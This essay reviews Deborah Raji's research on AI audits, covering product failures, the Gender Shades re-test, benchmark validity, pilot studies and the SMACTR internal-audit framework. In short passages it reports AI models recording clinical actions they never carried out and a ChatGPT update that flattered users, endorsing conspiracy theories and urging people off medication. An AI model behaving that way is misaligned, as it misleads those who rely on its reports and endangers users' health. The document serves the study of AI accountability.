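# Deborah Raji's research on AI audits and the SMACTR framework

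## What an AI audit is, and the case for first checking that a product works

An AI audit, often called an algorithmic audit, evaluates an AI system, or the way its makers built it, against a stated standard. Its purpose is to hold someone answerable for the result. The standard may be a law, a company's published principles or the maker's own claims about the product. Cen and Alur (2024) count risk assessments before launch, ongoing monitoring and compliance tests as audits if the auditor sets the criteria in advance.

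Audits differ in who does the work. In a first-party (or internal) audit, employees examine their own organisation's system, as when a bank's risk staff test a loan-scoring model before the bank uses it. If the bank hires a consultancy to do this, it is a second-party audit. In a third-party audit, outsiders with no contract with the organisation, such as researchers, journalists or civil society groups, examine the system. For example, Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* reports that a University of Pennsylvania research group ran a large-scale evaluation of chatbots including ChatGPT and Claude and presented it at a 2026 conference.

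Inioluwa Deborah Raji is a computer scientist who has run audits from the outside and designed them for use on the inside. She has worked with the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI products. Raji's CV also lists a student post at Google in 2018 and 2019, paired with its Ethical AI team, then fellowships at the Partnership on AI, the AI Now Institute at New York University and the Mozilla Foundation, where she led a project on open-source audit tools until 2025. Raji now describes herself as a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and an academic fellow at the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. She was still completing her Berkeley doctorate when she gave MIT's *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* seminar in April 2026. Her main papers on audits, in order:

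- 2019: *Actionable Auditing*, with Joy Buolamwini, on what companies did after the Gender Shades audit publicly named their face-analysis products.
- 2020: *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, which introduced SMACTR, a five-stage procedure for internal audits.
- 2022: Raji, Kumar and colleagues' *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, on products that do not work, and *Outsider Oversight*, on third-party audits.
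- 2024: two studies, with Abeba Birhane, Victor Ojewale and others, of who audits AI and with what tools.
- 2025: papers on medical benchmarks, pilot experiments and reports from the public.

### Checking functionality first

The choice of what an audit should check comes before the choice of auditor. Raji and colleagues would start with functionality, meaning whether the product does what its maker says it does. They admit that functionality is hard to define. "Fit for its intended use" fails when the intended use is impossible. "Lives up to the vendor's claims" fails when the vendor claims too little to solve the buyer's problem, and "meets people's expectations" is broad enough to include nearly all of AI ethics. So they worked backwards from a catalogue of failures.

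They began with the AIAAIC repository, a public spreadsheet of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies that journalists help to fill. They kept the 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which someone had presented the technology as AI, machine learning or data-driven, and in which the reported harm came from a failure of the technology itself. They tagged each case with a cause, then merged and regrouped the tags over several rounds into four classes. They illustrated each class with well-known cases from the press and the research literature.

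Some products are built to do an impossible task. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would infer criminality from a person's face, "with no racial bias". There is no plausible link between a person's face and criminality, so better engineering could not have made the software work. Other tasks are impossible only in practice. Predictive policing needs accurate records of when and where crimes happen, but police records partly reflect where officers go and which victims report.

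Engineering failures are mistakes in design or construction, or missing safeguards. In 2011, Idaho began building a formula to set Medicaid assistance limits for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. When some of them reported sudden cuts, the state called the formula a trade secret and disclosed it only after a class action. The developers had thrown out two-thirds of their historical records because of data errors and built the formula on the rest. The officials who heard appeals did not catch the mistakes, because they thought they had no authority to question the formula's results.

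Some failures appear only after a system is deployed. Google's search engine, using a large language model, answered a query about what to do during a seizure with a list of things *not* to do, because the model had missed the negation. In Las Vegas, the problem was how police used face recognition. In one year, they used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their searches.

The last class, communication failure, covers false, inflated or misleading claims. The start-up ScaleFactor raised money on software that would supposedly replace small firms' accountants. Former employees said that dozens of human accountants, in Texas and the Philippines, did most of the work, and some customers received books full of errors.

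From these cases the authors argue roughly as follows.

1. Much AI ethics and policy takes it for granted that the product works. Audits of hiring software, for instance, usually check the four-fifths rule (each protected group's selection rate should reach 80% of the most-selected group's) and rarely ask whether the software can pick good employees.
2. Many products on the market do not work.
3. If a product works, its benefits can be set against its harms. If it does not, there is little or nothing on the benefit side, and it should not be on sale.
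4. Whether a product works is often easier to measure, and harder for the maker to dispute, than whether it is fair or trustworthy.
5. So an auditor should test functionality first.

The fourth step has a legal side, which the authors, including the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, develop at length. Someone who argues that an algorithm discriminates may need new law, or at least a difficult reading of old law, while someone who argues that it is defective can use existing law on defective goods. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against any materially misleading claim about a consumer product without proving that the seller meant to deceive. It can also act against practices likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. It cannot impose fines under the provision that gives it these powers, but it can seek an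 injunction, and its settlements often allow fines for later violations.

Product liability protects more people, since an injured person can sue without having bought the product, and the people whom an AI system harms are often not its customers. But as of 2022, defective software had never led to a product liability verdict. Courts doubted that software was a "product", and they tended to see the harm as lost money and a matter for contract law. The authors attribute these doubts mostly to unease about intangible injuries, and expect them to matter less now that people recognise many concrete harms from AI. The complexity of software is a separate obstacle. No amount of testing can guarantee code without bugs, so a court will struggle to say how much testing is enough. The authors answer that their cases do not depend on unforeseeable bugs. A system that cannot do its basic job is an easier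 case, and courts increasingly accept a product's failure at its evident purpose as circumstantial proof of a defect. Under warranty law, the buyer can recover roughly the purchase price. Fraud claims are possible in principle, though the authors concede that none of their examples clearly amounts to fraud.

### How well the argument holds

The second step is weak because 283 incidents cannot support the paper's opening claim that deployed AI systems "often do not work". Nobody counted the systems that worked, so the incidents don't give a failure rate. Journalists also write up what is striking, and the filter kept only failures. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) later made much the same point about incident databases in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, observing that analysts can do little with them beyond counting news events by type and severity.

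The lack of a failure rate matters more for some conclusions than for others. A hospital or police force that knows all four kinds of failure have reached the market has reason enough to demand evidence before it buys, whatever the rate. Raji and her co-authors use the catalogue mainly to show how many different ways products can fail, and it does show that. But they also want policymakers to give functionality higher priority, and for that it would matter a good deal whether one product in three fails or one in three hundred.

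A product that works can still do harm. The New Orleans police used face-recognition software that the city had banned, which would have been objectionable even if every match had been correct. Raji and colleagues call functionality a "necessary first step" and a minimum requirement for mass deployment, so the harms and benefits of a product that passes the test must still be weighed. They add that discrimination claims are easier to win when the tool is useless, because an employer cannot defend a biased test that predicts nothing.

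A harder problem, to my knowledge of the cases they chose, lies inside the test itself.

Deciding whether a product works can mean deciding which errors matter. In 2015 the Educational Testing Service used voice recognition to look for cheating on English tests taken by foreign students in Britain. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid, and the Home Office began cancelling visas. Experts' estimates of the error rate ran from 1% to 30%. Even at 1%, whether the system "worked" depends on how many wrongly accused students one will accept for each cheat caught. The functionality test was meant to come before ethical questions of this kind.

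The systems in the catalogue date from 2021 or earlier, and AI has since become far more capable, which has removed many of these failures. Current language models rarely misread a "not" the way Google's did. In medicine, *PatientAgentBench* (2026) tested ten models on 12,000 simulated patient conversations. The weakest models recorded clinical actions they had never carried out and left out crisis resources in mental-health emergencies. The strongest reliably escalated clear emergencies and completed nearly all their tasks, although some gaps in quality remained.

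Other failures have little to do with capability. A better model still can't tell from a face whether someone is a criminal, and it can't recover crime reports that nobody filed. It also doesn't give a benefits office a working appeals process, stop the police from uploading bad photographs, or stop a salesperson from misleading customers. Strong systems also fail in new ways. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users found it endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later.

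The 2022 paper says in an aside that fears of losing control of AI are "extremely premature", because the industry could not yet get systems to carry out clearly stated goals. No other part of the paper has aged as badly. Timnit Gebru, a co-author of the SMACTR paper, still holds a version of this view. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru argues that company leaders talk up superintelligence "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems", and so escape liability under existing law. Gebru may be right about the lobbying, but "faulty, unreliable" is too blunt as a general description of the best current models. A system can also fail at particular jobs and still be capable enough to be dangerous.

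### Evaluation beyond benchmarks

If capability removes some failures but not others, an auditor needs methods to find the rest. Raji gave a lecture on this subject at Toronto, Chicago and MIT in March and April 2026. The abstract for the University of Chicago's *Beyond the Benchmarking Paradigm* (2026) proposes adding workflow simulations, pilot experiments and incident reporting to benchmarks, the fixed question sets on which developers compare models. Its case studies come from healthcare and government.

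The complaint about benchmarks concerns construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025), which Raji co-wrote, argues that medical benchmarks borrow questions from licensing exams, which are a poor stand-in for doctors' work. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) cites a review of 53 medical AI benchmarks, of which 94% did not test robustness and 96% did not examine how a model handles uncertainty.

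Bad scores deserve the same suspicion as good ones. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski discusses a finding that how often a health chatbot under-triaged cases (treated them as less urgent than they were) depended heavily on the format of the test. He also asks whether people would have blamed the tool or the exam if OpenEvidence's AI, which scored 100% on the US medical licensing exam, had done badly.

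A workflow simulation resembles the actual job more closely. For example, *CHI-Bench* (2026), which is not Raji's work, simulates 20 everyday healthcare applications, with 50 invented patients and about 90 invented staff. An AI agent must get an insurer's approval for a treatment, review such a request for the insurer, or write a care plan. Raji told Science News, in *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, that to design better tests, researchers should interview practitioners about their actual workflow and collect real queries from pilot programs.

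A pilot adds the people who will use the system, which makes its effects harder to measure. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) discuss a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which one judge saw a risk score for defendants in even-numbered cases and none in odd-numbered cases. The usual analysis assumes that showing the score in one case doesn't affect decisions in the others. Raji and Liu doubt this because a judge who sees the score only half the time may fall back on habit and give it less weight than one who sees it every time.

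In their simplest model, the chance that a judge follows the score when it conflicts with the judge's own view is *b* + *a* × (the share of earlier cases with a score). Suppose, for illustration, that *b* = 0.3, *a* = 0.4, and following every score would raise the detention rate by 20 percentage points. A judge who sees scores in half the cases follows 50% of them, and the trial measures an effect of 10 points. A judge who always sees them follows 70%, for an effect of 14 points. The trial therefore understates the effect of adopting the score permanently. But if judges tire of "high risk" warnings, a judge who sees scores in only half the cases follows a larger share of the warnings than one who always sees scores, and the trial overstates the effect.

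Raji and Liu then reran the Dane County data with simulated judges. Changing how often each judge saw scores altered the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. These simulations assume the behaviour in question, so they show how far off a pilot could be, but not how judges really behave. The original researchers had tested for spillover between cases and found none that was statistically significant. Raji and Liu reply that this test could not have detected an effect of the overall share of cases with scores, because it shuffled the order of cases but kept that share fixed. They propose randomising judges as well as cases, which would require more than Dane County's one judge.

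Simulations and pilots mostly catch what their designers thought to look for. For the rest, Dai, Raji and colleagues propose that anyone whom a system affects should be able to report a bad experience with it, and that some organisation should pool the reports, look for patterns and act on them. Their model is the US reporting system for vaccine side effects, where analysis of pooled reports helped to establish that heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination was concentrated in younger men. The organisation could be the developer, an outside body or a client such as a hospital. (They call the client a "second party", a different use of the term from the hired auditor above.)

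*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports an early test at a California hospital system, based on doctors' comments about software that drafts notes from patient visits. The researchers found 467 comments across 50,123 visits. Of those related to safety, 18.5% concerned medication errors such as wrong names or doses. But only 55 of the 470 doctors commented, and one of them wrote 151 of the comments. Doctors may also fix an error without reporting it. The researchers therefore treat the comments as signals that problems exist and don't estimate how common those problems are. The 283 cases have the same limitation.

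An audit report also has little effect unless someone acts on it. In 2020 and 2021, the Mozilla Foundation gathered data from volunteers' browsers and found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for the videos people regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result.

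## What happened when biased face-analysis products were publicly named

In the late 2010s, any app developer could sign up to use face-analysis software, send in photographs and see the results. This made the software easier for outsiders to check than YouTube's algorithm, which they could not easily check for changes. An auditor could test the face-analysis products, publish the companies' names, and run the same photographs again a year later.

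Joy Buolamwini, who is Black, was a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab when she submitted selfies to several commercial face-analysis programs. Several found no face, and those that did find one got her gender wrong, according to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*. To test this systematically, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, examined how products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) performed on one narrow task, saying whether a photograph shows a man or a woman. They had black-box access, so they could see the products' answers but not the models or the training data.

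"Gender Shades" used a new benchmark because two existing ones were about 80% and 86% lighter-skinned. The new one contained the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist placed each face on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale of skin types, and the paper counted the first three types as "lighter" and the rest as "darker". In tests in April and May 2017, no product misclassified the gender of more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but error rates for darker-skinned women ranged from 20.8% to 34.7%.

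Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poor photographs could explain this pattern, since some of the African portraits varied more in pose and lighting. They analyzed the South African portraits separately because those were consistent and showed people of many skin types. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's mistakes on those portraits were on darker-skinned women.

The researchers released the results in stages, much as security researchers do with software vulnerabilities. On 19 December 2017 they sent the three companies the paper with the company names removed. *The New York Times* published the names on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini presented the paper at a conference two weeks later, along with IBM's results for an updated product. Raji and Buolamwini later proposed this sequence as a general procedure called "coordinated bias disclosure," in which auditors document the problem,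 give the company time to respond, then publish the names and the responses together. They also recommend naming several competitors at once, so that if one fixes its product, the others feel pressure to follow.

### The August 2018 re-test

All three companies released new versions within about six months of the December notice. On 21 August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the parliamentary portraits through the new versions, and they reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested two companies that *Gender Shades* had not covered: Amazon, which was promoting its Rekognition software to police, and Kairos, a small firm whose chief executive had responded publicly to the first audit.

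Their main measure was subgroup error, the number of wrong answers for a group divided by the number of faces in that group for which the product gave an answer. These were the results for darker-skinned women:

| Product | May 2017 | August 2018 | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.52% | −19.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | −30.4 |
| IBM | 34.7% | 16.97% | −17.7 |
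| Amazon | not tested | 31.37% | unknown |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.50% | unknown |

The paper describes these changes as a "17.7% - 30.4% reduction in error", but the figures are percentage points. In relative terms, Microsoft eliminated about 93% of its errors on darker-skinned women, Face++ 88% and IBM only half. The benchmark contains about 270 darker-skinned women, so Microsoft made roughly four errors after the reduction, while IBM still made about 46.

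The error gap between the worst-served and best-served groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.52 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.71 at IBM. Overall error also fell by between 5.7 and 8.3 points, so the companies did not narrow the gap by making their products less accurate overall. But darker-skinned women remained the worst-served group in every product. "Actionable Auditing" overstates the results when it describes "universal improvement" across subgroups, since its own table shows that Face++ did slightly worse on men than the year before.

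### Did naming cause the improvement?

There is decent circumstantial evidence that public naming prompted the improvements. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, and the largest gains were for the group that the audit had singled out. VentureBeat reports that Microsoft expanded its training data across skin tones, genders and ages in June 2018. In August 2018, Amazon and Kairos, which nobody had named, had overall error rates of 8.66% and 6.60%, similar to the named companies' 2017 rates of 6.3% for Microsoft, 10.0% for Face++ and 12.1% for IBM.

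That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. Amazon might have improved faster than Microsoft over the year, or not at all. Both companies updated their software soon after the re-test, Kairos in October and Amazon in November. The paper naming them didn't come out until January 2019, so unless they already knew their results, publication can't explain those updates. A re-test in December might have found a much smaller difference between the named and unnamed companies.

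Kairos was also an imperfect comparison, because it had read the first audit, *Gender Shades*, and taken it seriously. If *Gender Shades* led unnamed companies to improve too, comparing them with the named ones would understate its effect.

In February 2018 Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT News that the company had been working on its new model for roughly eight to nine months, which puts the start in mid-2017, well before the December notice. Puri said the model "isn't specifically a response to" Buolamwini's paper, though IBM had set out to address her questions and had checked the model against the benchmark.

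The audit probably showed companies which errors to fix and made it embarrassing to delay, but nobody knows how much they would have fixed without it. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of bias in image generators, still cites the re-test as showing that public evaluations "can prompt meaningful changes", which is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

The products may also have improved less than their benchmark scores did. Raji and Buolamwini say that no company had been given the benchmark, but *Gender Shades* explained how to rebuild it from public websites, and IBM ran its own version. A company could have tuned its product to the benchmark's portraits of parliamentarians without making it more accurate on other faces. Later tests on other faces, described below, make this less likely for Microsoft's gender classification.

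The definition of subgroup error also leaves out every face that a product fails to detect. If an update made the software stop detecting faces in the hardest photographs of darker-skinned women, its measured error would fall, although it would serve those women no better. Buolamwini has criticised other studies for counting only detected faces, and the criticism applies here too.

### Confidence thresholds

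In its own test, IBM measured an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the 16.97% that Raji and Buolamwini found. Much of the difference comes from which answers each side counted. IBM's software gave a confidence score with every answer, and IBM counted only answers scored above 99%. The auditors took whichever label, male or female, had the higher score.

For example, a product that misclassifies 17 of 100 women has an error rate of 17%. If only 60 of its answers clear the 99% confidence threshold and two of those are wrong, the error rate drops to 3.3%, but the other 40 women get no usable answer. Some groups would also lose more answers than others. In the 2017 tests, IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. An error rate that counts only answers above a threshold is therefore hard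 to interpret unless the company also reports how many people in each group fall below it.

In its *Note to Press* (2019), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, faulted the researchers for ignoring confidence thresholds. ITIF has a point, and Raji and Buolamwini themselves say that future audits should examine them. But ITIF gives IBM's figure in the first study as 16.97%, which is the re-test result. The first study found 34.7%, so ITIF's comparison understates how bad IBM's product had been.

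### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed nearly everything in the paper. In *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran AI at Amazon Web Services, called it misleading. His main complaint was that it tested facial *analysis*, which guesses attributes such as gender, while the public was worried about facial *recognition*, which matches a face to a particular person. Amazon said the two used different technology and training data.

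Buolamwini replied that any system that analyses faces needs checking for harmful bias, and that police can use gender to narrow a search. Researchers including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, supported her in an open letter. Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019) quotes them saying bias in one system "is cause for concern in the other".

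These errors do seem to be cause for concern, but they don't measure how well a product recognizes faces, since one that mistakes women for men might still match faces well. Better evidence came later in 2019, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face-recognition algorithms. In one-to-one matching, where software decides whether two photographs show the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. African American women often had the highest rates. These results support the researchers' general worry about recognition, but they don't establish how Rekognition performed. Amazon pointed out that outsiders could not download Rekognition to test it the way NIST then tested algorithms. The figures are also from 2019 and don't describe the algorithms on sale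 now.

Amazon's second defence was that it recommended police use a 99% confidence threshold. It said that when it compared parliamentary photographs with a database of a million faces at that threshold, it got no false matches. That is a good result, but Amazon did not say how many true matches the threshold had excluded. But a spokesperson for the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which used Rekognition, said, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." The office later explained that it used matches only as leads and that officers made the decisions. Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* also reports Buolamwini's point that a high score may just mean that the software has assigned high confidence to a wrong answer.

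Amazon's objection about the software version was stronger. The re-test used the August software, and Amazon had made large changes in November. Amazon said it had since tested the new version on 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in how accurately it classified gender. Buolamwini answered that Amazon had given too little information about its test images for anyone to assess the result, and asked how many customers had moved to the new version. Both points are fair, but later evidence suggests that Amazon's claim about gender classification was true.

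### What the companies had not fixed

That evidence appears in *Saving Face* (2020), which Raji wrote with several colleagues. They built a new benchmark, CelebSET, from photographs of 80 celebrities and tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company that earlier audits had not covered. Besides gender classification, they tested four other tasks: estimating age, detecting a smile, naming the celebrity, and finding the face in the picture.

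On this benchmark, Microsoft classified gender correctly 99.94% of the time and Amazon 99.75%, with error gaps between their best-served and worst-served groups of only 0.25 and 0.50 points. On age, Microsoft was right 74.09% of the time and Amazon 58.40%, with error gaps of 29.47 and 29.10 points.

The companies may well have fixed the task on which they had been shamed and neglected the rest, but the results don't establish this. CelebSET was not balanced by age, so some of the gap could come from the ages of the people in each group. If software is less accurate on older faces, and one group of celebrities is older than another, it will be less accurate on the older group whatever their skin colour or sex. There was also no earlier measurement of age estimation to compare with. And guessing an age is harder than choosing between two labels, which explains some of the low accuracy.

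When *Two-Face* (2021) re-tested products on CelebSET, gender accuracy was marginally lower than in the earlier audit, and age accuracy had dropped by more than 15% for both Amazon and Microsoft. Results on clean portraits also gave buyers little information about how the products would handle bad photographs. When *Two-Face* added visual noise to the photographs with a free image editor, Microsoft's accuracy for Black and white celebrities differed by at least 30% on every task.

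*Saving Face* uses the audits to set out two choices that an auditor has to make well, one of which is scope. A narrow audit pressures a company to fix a particular thing but gives it no reason to fix anything else. The difference between gender and age on CelebSET is the obvious example.

The other is whether to examine procedure as well as results: how a company collects its data, what it tells customers, and how customers then use the product. In the threshold dispute, for example, testing the product on photographs would not have revealed that a sheriff's office was ignoring Amazon's advice. Outsiders can learn only some of this, which is one reason to want audits inside the company too.

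The paper also describes three conflicts that careful design can't fully remove.

A fair test needs many faces from groups that older datasets left out, but collecting those faces can harm the same people. After *Gender Shades*, IBM built a more varied dataset, Diversity in Faces, from photographs people had posted on Flickr. The licences allowed reuse, but nobody in the pictures had agreed to have their face used to train face recognition.

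The intersectional comparison of darker-skinned women with lighter-skinned men exposed errors that an average would have hidden, but it required the auditors to sort everyone into a few fixed groups. They labelled parliamentarians male or female from their names, titles and appearance, because the products used those two labels. *Gender Shades* acknowledged that this left out transgender identities. An audit built on these labels could not measure how the products treated transgender people.

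Publishing a benchmark lets others check the audit, but it also lets companies tune their products to it and spreads the photographs further. The Algorithmic Justice League says in *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* that it will no longer distribute the parliamentary portraits, because European data-protection law now covers many of them. It offered the products' original outputs instead. Researchers can use these to recheck the 2017 calculations, but they can't download the portraits from the group to test a new product.

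*Saving Face* concludes that an audit can justify stopping a product but can't by itself justify deploying one. This makes sense, because one serious failure may be enough to show that a product is unfit, while a pass covers only the tasks, people and conditions that the auditor tested. Even accurate face recognition can be objectionable, as in the New Orleans case. I would add that a failure justifies stopping a product only for uses where that failure matters. Amazon's errors on gender were a strong reason not to use its gender classifier, but a much weaker reason to reject its face matching.

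### Restrictions and withdrawals

IBM and Kairos responded to the audits by restricting access to their face-analysis products, which made it harder for outsiders to repeat the tests. Restricting a flawed product may protect the public, but it also removes the easy access that this kind of research depended on.

The bigger withdrawals came in June 2020, during the protests that followed the police murder of George Floyd. IBM left the face-recognition market and shut down its service. Amazon paused police use of Rekognition for at least a year, and extended the pause indefinitely in 2021. Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to US police until a federal law regulated it. Activists and politicians had been citing *Gender Shades* for two years by then, including in a letter from Amazon shareholders and in letters from then-Senator Kamala Harris to federal agencies. The audits gave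 them evidence, but the timing suggests the protests did more to force the companies' decisions.

The three companies' commitments were voluntary and did not stop police from buying face recognition elsewhere. Microsoft later went further, announcing that in 2023 it would retire gender classification, the task tested in the original audit, from its face-analysis service, along with its tools for guessing age and emotion.

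## SMACTR: five stages for auditing an AI product inside a company

Buolamwini and Gebru tested face-analysis products that were already on sale, so the errors had already reached customers. With only black-box access, outsiders could not tell which development decisions had caused them. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues designed an audit for a company's own employees to carry out before launch. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. Employees can examine training data and unfinished versions of a model, which companies often keep from outsiders as trade secrets. They can also interview the engineers and recommend changing or dropping the product before it harms anyone.

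A SMACTR audit has a different purpose from ordinary quality testing. "Closing the AI Accountability Gap," the 2020 paper that introduced the framework, compares an AI system to a power plant that generates electricity reliably but pollutes the area around it. The plant would pass engineers' usual tests, so someone else has to check for pollution. The paper assumes that companies already have established ways to check whether their AI works. Raji's 2022 paper, "The Fallacy of AI Functionality," is much more skeptical of that assumption.

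### Methods from older industries

Raji and her co-authors took three tools from aerospace, including the checklist and traceability. They say checklists should avoid yes/no questions, which encourage people to tick boxes without thinking. It is better to ask engineers to describe how they assessed a risk. Traceability is the ability to follow each requirement from its source to the part of the design that meets it. AI makes this difficult, since developers often can't say where a large dataset came from or what a particular model weight does.

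The third is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which ranks the ways a product could fail. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) describes a version in which analysts score each failure from 1 to 10 for likelihood and for detection, where a high detection score means the failure is hard to catch. They also score its severity, and they usually multiply the three scores into a "risk priority number". Suppose a photo booth often ignores certain customers (severity 3, likelihood 8, detection 5) and might leak stored photographs (severity 9, likelihood 2, detection 6). Ignoring customers scores 120 and the leak scores 108, so ignoring customers ranks first, although a leak would be far more severe. Multiplying can push a rare disaster down the list, so a sensible team would also check the severity scores separately.

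SMACTR's design history file comes from medical-device law. American manufacturers must keep a record of each device's design decisions, tests, changes and risk analyses, so that an inspector can check how they developed it. Under that law, scrutiny also depends on a product's intended use. A flat wooden stick is a medical device if its maker sells it as a tongue depressor, but not if it holds an ice lolly. An image classifier likewise carries very different risks when used to detect tumours than when used to detect cats.

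The authors took from finance the idea that internal auditors should have nearly unrestricted access to people and records. They also cite tax compliance surveys that found a fixed, vetted audit method was among the most effective ways to get companies to respect the results. This is one reason they prescribe stages and documents.

### The five stages, applied to a photo booth

SMACTR stands for Scoping, Mapping, Artifact Collection, Testing and Reflection. An artifact is a document that a stage requires or produces. Raji and her coauthors illustrate the stages with two invented companies. Company X is a consultancy whose AI principles cover transparency, fairness, safety, responsibility and privacy. Its client, Happy-Go-Lucky, wants photo booths that take the picture when the customer smiles.

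In the scoping stage, the auditors establish what the product is for and whom it could hurt. The product team gives them its requirements document and confirms which principles apply. The auditors interact little with the system itself. They look at similar products and write an ethical review of the proposed use, which should draw on independent experts and people from marginalised groups. They also write a social impact assessment, which describes how the product could affect people's health, rights and communities, and how severely. For the photo booth, the worst harms they foresee are inconvenience and customers feeling excluded or dissatisfied.

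In the Mapping stage, the auditors find out who built what. They draw up a stakeholder map, review existing design records, and interview engineers and product staff. The interviews should reveal choices that performance figures don't show, such as whether the team prefers false alarms to missed cases. The FMEA also starts at this stage, so the auditors know which risks to test first. At Company X, they realise the booth could fail autistic customers whose expressions differ from those the software expects, people from cultures with other norms about smiling, and anyone who wants a serious portrait.

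Artifact Collection checks that the paperwork exists. The auditors work through a checklist of the documents that development should have produced. If some are missing, they may require the product team to write them, or write them themselves. Two matter most:

- A *model card* describes a model: how its developers built it, what they intend it for, and how well it performs for different groups of people.
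- A *datasheet* describes a dataset: who collected it, how and why, what it contains, and whether anyone reviewed the ethics of collecting it.

Both formats are older than SMACTR, and some of its authors had helped create them. Google Cloud was already using model cards for some of its models when the paper came out, according to VentureBeat's *Google researchers release audit framework to close AI accountability gap*.

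The booth's model card includes a warning against treating a smile as proof that someone is happy. Its datasheet covers CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and lists the faces as 58.1% female and 77.8% aged 45 or under. It also lists 14.2% as lighter-skinned and 85.8% as darker-skinned, but these two figures are swapped. *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019) gives 14.2% as darker and 85.8% as lighter. The error would matter in a real audit because the SMACTR paper suggests adding more faces from the groups that CelebA under-represents. A team that trusted the datasheet would add lighter-skinned faces and make the imbalance worse. The checklist would not catch the error, since it requires a datasheet but not a check of its numbers.

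The auditors do most of their own experiments in the Testing stage. They run adversarial tests, choosing inputs to provoke the failures listed in the FMEA. For the booth, these would be photographs likely to confuse a smile detector. The auditors then chart each risk as high, mid or low, based on its likelihood and severity. They estimate likelihood partly from the tests and use the severity they judged in the earlier stages. In the example, the detector works less well for some under-represented groups, which threatens the fairness principle. Using photographs of faces also threatens privacy, because they are biometric data.

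In the Reflection stage, the auditors compare these results with the principles from Scoping, update the risk analysis and agree on a mitigation plan with the engineers. Company X might retrain the detector on more varied faces, leave the automatic trigger off until a customer opts in, and tell customers how it stores their pictures. An "algorithmic design history file" gathers the documents from every stage so someone can later reconstruct the main decisions, and a summary report condenses the file. Company X could approve the booth once the fixes are in place.

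The paper's other invented client wants a tool to screen for child abuse. A false positive could separate a family that might have recovered, and a false negative could leave a child injured or dead. The auditors would test the tool on varied profiles, changing details that correlate with race or income to see whether its predictions shift. They might conclude that Company X should stall or cancel the project. Better training data would not settle whether anyone should use such a tool, or whether the team can carry out the mitigation plan. The authors don't say which findings would be bad enough to cancel the project.

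### What happened on real systems

Both clients and their test results are hypothetical, so the paper sets out a complete audit procedure, with filled-in templates for the photo booth, without showing that companies following it release safer products. The comparison with older industries gives some support, since aviation is very safe, but the authors credit that record to manufacturers, airlines, governments and regulators together. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as a sign that "safety is never finished", and warn separately that business interests can erode standards.

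The best evidence from a real system comes from medicine, where Liu, Glocker and colleagues adapted SMACTR for hospitals as well as developers in *The medical algorithmic audit* (2022). They dropped the company's principles as the starting point because medical AI already shares the aim of improving patients' health and distributing care fairly. Scoping defines the system's intended use and impact, such as admitting patients to surgery sooner. Mapping covers the clinical pathway around the software, including the safeguards that might catch its mistakes. They warn that the risk priority number only ranks risks, and that auditors should not treat any particular value as safe.

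Liu and colleagues' adaptation weakens one argument for auditing from the inside, because it suggests that auditors gain more from the developer's records and the ability to run tests than from the model's inner workings. They consider the full training data a low priority, since a model can make almost no errors on it and still fail in a hospital. They also think auditors can get most of the benefit of seeing a model's code by running the model on new cases. They do want developers to provide datasheets and a description of how data reaches the model.

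Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, applied the method to a model some of them had built to spot hip fractures on X-rays. On 200 fractured and 200 unfractured hips, the model caught 95.5% of the fractures and correctly cleared 99.5% of the unfractured hips. The best of five radiologists caught 94.5% of the fractures, and none cleared more than 97.5% of the unfractured hips. Breaking the results down by age, sex and type of fracture revealed nothing alarming.

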